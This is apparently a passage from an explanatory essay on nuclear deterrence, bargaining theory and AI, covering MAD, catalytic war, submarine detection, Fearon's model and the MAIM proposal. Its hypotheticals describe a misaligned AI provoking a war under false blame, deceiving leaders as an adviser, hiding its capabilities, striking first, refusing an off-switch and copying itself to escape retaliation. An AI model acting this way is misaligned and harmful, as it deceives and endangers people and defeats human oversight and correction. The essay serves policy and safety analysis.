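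Mutually assured destruction doesn't protect against a mistaken strike. Because each state is sure to retaliate, one mistake could destroy both. The best protection is time to investigate before launching, which a state gives up if it relies on launch on warning.

The AI's gain would be far from certain, however. It could not control how far the fighting spread, and a war could destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed, whoever got the blame. If the crisis ended without a war, the two governments might compare their evidence and discover a common enemy. No small nuclear power has started a catalytic war in the decades such powers have existed, but this is only mildly reassuring, because their leaders had cities and trade to lose.

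### Finding something to destroy

A nuclear state can threaten an enemy's population, but Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilian population to threaten. The obvious targets are data centres, and people live near many of them.

| Where the AI runs | What a nuclear strike on it would involve |
|---|---|
| In the threatened state's own cities | Killing that state's citizens |
| In a rival nuclear state | Starting a war with a government that may not have controlled the AI |
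| In an allied or neutral country | Killing people who had no part in the attack |
| In several countries at once | Several of these, with no certainty of destroying every copy |

An AI could reasonably doubt that any government would carry out such a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They are writing about conflict between states, but remote sites would also make a threat against an AI more believable, as long as the AI had no copies elsewhere.

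If the AI runs on computers that the threatened state controls, the state does not need nuclear weapons to retaliate, because officials can cut the power. Threatening to do that is much more credible than threatening a nuclear strike, but it may still not deter the AI. An AI that expects to be shut down anyway has little to lose, so people would also have to promise to leave it running if it behaved. They would have good reasons not to keep such a promise to a misaligned AI.

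### Whether retaliation would stay assured

Advanced AI might also weaken the forces that would retaliate, a danger that mostly concerns one state using AI against another. In a November 2025 discussion with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways for an attacker to escape retaliation: destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, disabling its command system, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

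Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and could direct fleets of underwater drones. But Winter-Levy notes that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, that radar barely penetrates seawater, and that submarines are so quiet that some have collided by accident. The defender can also use decoys and jamming. The US Navy once had a temporary advantage, when it was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

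Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, and AI could search satellite images for them faster than human analysts can. But Lalwani argues that cheap measures such as netting over roads, decoy vehicles and movement at night would make the search much harder. According to a later article for the Modern War Institute, AI could also improve concealment and decoys as much as it improves detection, so any advantage might be brief and hard to measure.

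An attacker would need to destroy nearly everything. The table shows how quickly small failure rates add up, assuming each weapon's fate is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Failures would probably not be independent, because a single countermeasure the attacker had missed could save every submarine. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation against the real targets.

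Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on the command system the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, but the networks that connect leaders to their forces are more exposed. States protect these networks with separate backups, and an intruder who was caught might provoke the war it hoped to win safely. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation if a government had given its forces instructions in advance, as Britain does with its letters of last resort.

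Missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) disputes this last point. He argues that retaliatory forces have been safe because countering them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Against missiles that cost $1 million each, the defence loses the race if an interceptor costs $10 million but wins it if an interceptor costs $100,000. Networks of satellites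 and underwater drones for tracking submarines would also become affordable.

His numbers don't quite support the conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but his example needs a hundredfold saving. He also examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Automating all of that work would make rockets two or three times cheaper. Making them ten times cheaper would also require cutting the remaining costs, such as assembly and materials, by two thirds or more. His more general point still holds, because a state with a large lead in AI could afford defences and sensors that its rivals could not match.

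Much depends on how fast AI gives one state an advantage. Winter-Levy compares this with how fast other states adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors long before the equipment was ready. But they might not notice if a state became much better at analysing data it already collected, so a dangerous gap could open without warning. Even the fear of such a gap could start an arms race.

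Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. In the classic view of MAD, destroying 90% of the enemy's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who agreed with them might attack with imperfect information.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Her point is that leaders would hesitate. The question matters even more if the AI is misaligned, because an adviser trying to start a war could make that claim whether or not it was true, and nobody could check it without attacking.

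### Being understood

An attacker also has to know what would trigger retaliation and believe that it would follow. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table applies them to nuclear states and to an AI acting for itself.

| Condition | Nuclear state | AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't do harm without crossing a stated line | A nuclear launch crosses it | It could provoke a war without launching anything |
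| The defender can see the line being crossed | Usually, with satellites and radar | Not if another state gets the blame |
| The defender can explain the line clearly | Yes, after decades of practice | Yes, but without precedents |
| The defender has the means to punish | Yes, if its submarines survive | Doubtful if the AI has many copies |
| The defender has the will to punish | Uncertain, but hard to rule out | Weaker if the target is in a friendly city |
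| The punishment outweighs the gain | Nearly always | Depends on what the AI needs |
| The attacker responds to costs and benefits | Usually | Probably, but only to costs that affect its goals |

Explaining the threat to an AI is probably the easiest part of deterring it, since language models can already describe how deterrence works. People would find it harder to understand the AI. Governments adjust their threats by watching how an opponent reacts, and Goldstein stresses that developers have little insight into how AI systems pursue their goals. An AI that appeared to back down might be deterred, or it might be waiting for a better opportunity.

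### From threats to bargains

If threats are unreliable, people and AI systems might instead agree on terms that both prefer to war. Goldstein analyses this possibility with a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Two sides compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. A side with probability p of winning therefore expects war to be worth p(1 − d).

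If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of those resources to each side. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both. Because war destroys resources the two sides could have shared, some peaceful deal always exists if they agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep it.

Goldstein uses the same d for both sides. But a nuclear war might destroy much more of what people value than of what an AI needs. The right-hand column below is an extension not in his paper. It keeps the chance of victory at 50% but assumes that the AI would lose 20% of the pot's value and humanity would lose 95%.

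| | Both would lose 20% | AI would lose 20%, humanity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the AI | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value of war to humanity | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| AI's share in deals that both prefer to war | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.975 |
| AI's share if they split the gains from peace equally | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Peace is still possible, and the range of acceptable deals is wider than before. But the terms are much worse for people, who would rather keep 3% of the pot than fight. The AI is no more likely to win in the second case, and it can demand more only because fighting would harm it less.

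People could improve their position by reducing their losses in a war, for example with food reserves and spare parts for the electricity grid. If humanity's loss fell from 95% to 60%, war would be worth 0.2 to it, and the AI could demand at most 0.8. Making war more damaging to the AI would lower the minimum it would accept, but not the maximum it could demand.

The model treats everything people value as something they can divide, but 3% of the world's resources might be too little to live on. It also assumes that the AI wants something people can give it, which may not be true.

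### Why they might fight anyway

Goldstein thinks three causes of war would be unusually powerful between people and AI: misjudged strength, shifts in power and a lack of shared limits.

If the two sides misjudge their strength, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each will then insist on at least 56%, and the two demands add up to 112%. Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win, because humans and AIs have never fought a war and scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory. Either side might also bluff. Some people may see no reason to bargain with an AI because they assume it could never be more than an obedient tool.

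In a war so destructive that the two sides' percentage losses add up to more than 100, disagreement about who would win cannot rule out peace by itself. In the case of unequal losses, an AI certain of victory would demand 0.8, and people certain of victory would demand only 0.05. Those demands add up to 0.85, which is less than 1, so a deal is still possible. It would be more dangerous for people to underestimate the damage. If they expected to lose 20% rather than 95%, and both sides were confident of winning, there would again be no acceptable deal.

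Shifting power is harder to deal with, because it can cause a war even if both sides have all the facts. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. War destroys 20% of each pot, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left of both. Humanity has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance in the second round, because the AI is improving. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to humanity. If humanity waits, the AI can push humanity's share in the second round down to 0.16. Even if the AI gave up the entire pot in the first round, humanity would get only 1.16 in total, less than it expects from attacking. The AI might promise better terms later, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

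If humanity would lose 95% in the same war, attacking now would be worth just 0.08, much less than waiting. People are therefore most tempted to attack while they can still defeat the AI with few losses. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its abilities or to strike first. Goldstein notes that gradual shifts in power leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones, and he proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow. Some agreements are hard to reach because they would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let the AI improve itself.

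Without shared limits, a small war could turn into a total one. In Goldstein's example, each side scores 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it scores 0 and the other scores 0.3. Each side does best by copying the other, so it will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often form that expectation without talking, by treating a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as an obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when both sides have similar things to protect, such as cities, civilians and prisoners, but an AI might have none of these.

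Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Governments could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a computing cluster. Either measure would also provide targets for retaliation. But having its own territory could make an AI less dependent on people, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter an AI that kept copies of itself elsewhere.

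Another of his proposals works against bargaining. He suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they would have trouble acting together. That would make a joint attack less likely, but it could also leave people with no one who could make and keep a promise on behalf of all the systems.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He writes that strategic models do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

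In the bargaining model, if an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 1% of the pot by fighting, war would be worth 98% of the pot to it. People could then keep at most 2% under any deal it preferred to war, and that share would shrink towards nothing as the AI grew stronger. Deterrence would fail at the same point, since people could no longer do the AI enough damage to matter. An earlier agreement would survive only if the AI cared about keeping its word or about the people it had made the agreement with.

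### Threatening governments instead

Hendrycks and colleagues would direct the threat at governments before such an AI exists. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from racing to build a dominant superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. Their responses would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. This avoids the problem of finding something to threaten, since a government has leaders, territory and investments to lose, but it does not deter an AI that has already escaped.

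The main criticism, which MIRI makes in detail, is that states would not know when to act and might not achieve much if they did. AI research becomes automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival crosses the line, and foreign spies would find the crossing hard to detect. Developers could also restore an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. A determined government may accept the risk of sabotage if it would only delay a project that might bring global dominance. Threatening wider attacks would be more frightening, but would make a conventional war between nuclear states more likely.

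Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge the proposal too strictly by the standards of MAD. They say the proposal relies on acting before a rival succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards, so a threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

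The comparison with the power grid is limited because a rival gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime but might expect to gain a great deal from superintelligence. Vague threats are also riskier when they involve pre-emption, because a government that misread ordinary AI research as a bid for dominance could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and regular talks to reduce that risk, and they reply that states would be tempted to sabotage one another's projects even without an agreed system.
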